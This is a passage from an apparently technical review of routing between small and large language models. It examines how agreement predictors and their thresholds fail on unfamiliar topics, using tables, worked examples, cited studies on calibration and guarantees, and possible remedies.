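| Answers kept | 4 | 8 |
| Kept answers that match the larger model's | 4 (100%) | 5 (63%) |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The AUROC is the same because the scores keep the same order. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would restore the old behaviour exactly, but the operator needs labelled queries on the new topic to know that.

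A linear probe's scores can easily shift together on a new topic. If all queries on the topic share some wording, their hidden states may share an offset δ. The probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues would then receive h + δ instead of h, which changes every score by the same amount, δ · w / ‖w‖. A shared offset is plausible in their city set because every question follows the pattern "In which country is the city of … located?"

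The results on that set fit this account. In the table, the middle column uses a threshold chosen on TriviaQA, and the last column uses a probe and threshold trained on the city questions. The accuracies appear to weight right and wrong answers equally, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | AUROC of the TriviaQA probe | Accuracy with its threshold | Accuracy after training on cities |
|---|---|---|---|
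| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

For Ministral, the probe ranks city questions better than trivia but classifies them no better than guessing. Three probes with the same AUROC of 0.88 have accuracies from 0.61 to 0.80. Papers that report only AUROC do not reveal this failure.

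A threshold can fail on a new topic because the models agree less often there, even if the predictor's scores are distributed as before within the agreeing and disagreeing queries. Suppose a system keeps the small model's answer on 90% of the queries where the models agree and 20% of those where they don't. On a topic where they agree 80% of the time, it keeps answers to 76% of all queries (72% with agreement and 4% without), so 95% of the kept answers match the larger model's. On a topic where they agree 40% of the time, it keeps answers to 48% (36% with agreement and 12% without), and only 75% of the kept answers match.

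*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with early predictions of whether a software agent will succeed. For agents running on models absent from the training data, confident predictions of failure had an average score of 0.96 but were correct only about 85% of the time. Predictions of success were most overconfident for the models with the lowest overall success rates (rank correlation −0.79).

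### Guarantees that do not travel

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) measures how often thresholds achieve their promised accuracy. The audit covers typed decision models, which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option in one pass. A system acts on the most probable option if that option's probability is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case on. The score is used to predict correctness rather than agreement, and it comes from the model's output rather than its hidden states, but an agreement predictor needs the same kind of threshold.

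Even on data from the same source, thresholds that had just met the accuracy target on a sample missed it in 147 of 190 evaluations. Among many candidate thresholds, some meet the target by luck, and the operator picks one of those. A stricter procedure called Learn then Test accepts a threshold only when a statistical test shows that accuracy is above the target, and its thresholds met the target in all 190 evaluations. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the kept answers are right requires at least 59 kept answers, even if none is wrong, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

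The proof covers only queries that resemble the sample. With a threshold set on English text, a model called Jev met a 95% accuracy guarantee in only 8 of 51 other locales. Ordinary typing errors also caused accuracy to fall below levels guaranteed on clean text.

*Lost in the Fallback* (2026) tests models that can choose a fallback option when none of the regular ones fits. It set thresholds so that at most 5% of cases with a valid regular option would end up in the fallback. On other datasets, the same thresholds produced a rate above 5% in 19 of 48 comparisons, with a maximum of 17.4%. In a routing system, the equivalent error would be sending a query to a larger model unnecessarily, rather than keeping a bad answer.

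*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) offers encouraging evidence on predicting agreement, but in a much easier setting. It compares eleven compressed models with their full-precision originals, which have far more in common than a small model and a separately trained larger one. The system keeps a compressed model's decision when the model's margin for it is wide enough and escalates the rest, with a target of at most 5% disagreement. The compressed model's decision differed from the original's in 2.9% of kept cases on average, and in 45.3% of escalated ones. The guarantee on disagreement holds only for patients like those in the sample.

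### When the larger model is weak on the new topic

Even a perfect agreement predictor can leave users with wrong answers. In an invented example, the two models agree on 60 of 100 queries about a familiar topic and on 60 of 100 about a new one, and the small model's answer is kept whenever they agree. On the familiar topic, 58 of the kept answers are right. On the new topic, only 30 are, because the larger model has learned little about it and often makes the same mistake as the small model. The share of kept answers that are right falls from 97% to 50%, although agreement is equally common and equally easy to predict on both topics.

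Shared mistakes on unfamiliar queries make agreement a less reliable sign of correctness, but they don't harm the routing. An operator who monitors only how often the models agree will see no change. When the models disagree on these queries, escalation also helps less, because the larger model's chance of being right is close to the small model's.

The corrected disagreement score of Noorani and colleagues has the same weakness because it depends on the larger model being calibrated. If the larger model is poorly calibrated on a new topic, the score favors escalating queries to a model whose confidence doesn't reflect its accuracy.

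Wu and colleagues mention shared mistakes as a limit of their router. In their example, the question is which biome has cold winters and pine forests. Both models answer "taiga", but the reference answer is "deciduous forests". The reference answer seems wrong, since taiga is the northern conifer forest. When two models agree and a benchmark marks both wrong, it makes sense to check the reference answer before counting this as a shared mistake.

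### ConsRoute on a changing stream of queries

Qiao and colleagues tested whether ConsRoute can adapt while in use. They ran it on a stream of RouterBench queries that were not used in training or the initial threshold search, divided into windows of 200. One version of the system kept its initial thresholds for each cluster of queries, while the other updated them after every window. The fixed version's accuracy "decreased slightly" along the stream, while the updated version's accuracy recovered after several updates and stayed higher. The paper plots both curves but doesn't give the figures or report how many queries each version escalated, so the updated version may have gained accuracy partly by using the larger models more.

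The stream and the training data both came from *RouterBench*, so although the mix of subjects can change along the way, an entirely new kind of query is unlikely to appear. The paper's main tests also overlap with the training benchmarks, so it is unknown how well ConsRoute predicts agreement on unfamiliar topics.

The design also limits what the updates can repair. ConsRoute assigns each query to the cluster with the nearest centre, however distant, and cannot mark a query as unfamiliar. If the training data contained no poetry, a request to translate a poem would still get the thresholds of some other group, perhaps common-sense questions. Changing those thresholds alters how many queries go to each model but not how the score ranks the queries. If the score no longer ranks a cluster's queries correctly, new thresholds can at most send nearly all of them to whichever model serves the cluster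 best.

Each update also requires knowing whether the returned answers were correct. In the experiment, this information came from reference answers or a judge model. For real use, Qiao and colleagues suggest automatic checks or delayed user feedback, but many kinds of query have neither. The system also never discards old results, so evidence from before a change keeps influencing the thresholds. In Brom's experiments with changing data, a more elaborate method of adjusting thresholds did better because it forgot old data faster.

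The windows are also small. With ten clusters, 200 queries would give each cluster about 20. Establishing 90% accuracy with 95% confidence takes at least 29 answers, all correct, so even 20 correct out of 20 isn't enough.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Broader training data is the best-supported way to improve prediction on unfamiliar queries. In RouterXBench, adding a missing kind of task to the training data raised AUROC on that task from about 0.5 to at least 0.66. Among the training sets that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried, the broadest, TriviaQA, generalized best. Both results are for predicting correctness. To train an agreement predictor, the larger model must also answer every added query, though perhaps not many queries are needed. In RouterXBench, 1,000 examples per dataset were too few, and going from 4,000 to 8,000 added little. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues'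 simpler probe worked fairly well with 160 examples and reached full performance with 2,560.

If only the scores have shifted, recalibration takes less data. The usual method replaces a score's log-odds z with a·z + b and fits a and b to labelled queries. As long as a is positive, the ranking stays the same. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends a few hundred labelled examples from the operator's own traffic. For one group of decisions in that study, answers with an average confidence of 0.95 were right only 72.2% of the time. Brom found that rechecking the threshold in every window met the guarantee more often when a change in the data made the model less accurate.

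Agreement can be labeled without knowing the correct answers, so an operator can send a random sample of the kept queries to the larger model as well and compare the two answers. If the system keeps 700 queries a day, checking 5% of them takes 35 extra calls a day and gives 70 comparisons in two days. Rare topics will hardly appear in such a sample, and the comparison can't show when the larger model is wrong.

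A system could also try to recognise unfamiliar queries. ConsRoute already calculates each query's distance from the nearest cluster centre, so it could escalate queries beyond some distance. But distance is an imperfect guide to where predictions fail. Probes trained on trivia rank simple sums well, though the two have little in common. ProbeDirichlet had an AUROC of only 0.58 on the humanities questions of MMLU-Pro, even though they resemble its training data. Yax and colleagues found that predictions further from the training data followed self-consistency more than accuracy, but the link was moderate.

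*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tests a related task, detecting when none of the offered options is right. With thresholds set to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid cases, the models detected between 12.5% and 98.9% of the invalid ones, depending on the model and dataset. On the question set TREC, two models with nearly the same AUROC (0.865 and 0.846) detected 34% and 45%.

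Escalating every unfamiliar query avoids relying on a score that may be meaningless, but it sends more queries to the larger model. If 20% of queries are unfamiliar and the system escalates 30% of the rest, the larger model's share rises from 30% to 44%. This increase is justified only where the larger model is clearly better than the small one, so the operator has to check some of the larger model's answers on the new topic. The escalated queries can also become training data once the small model has answered them.
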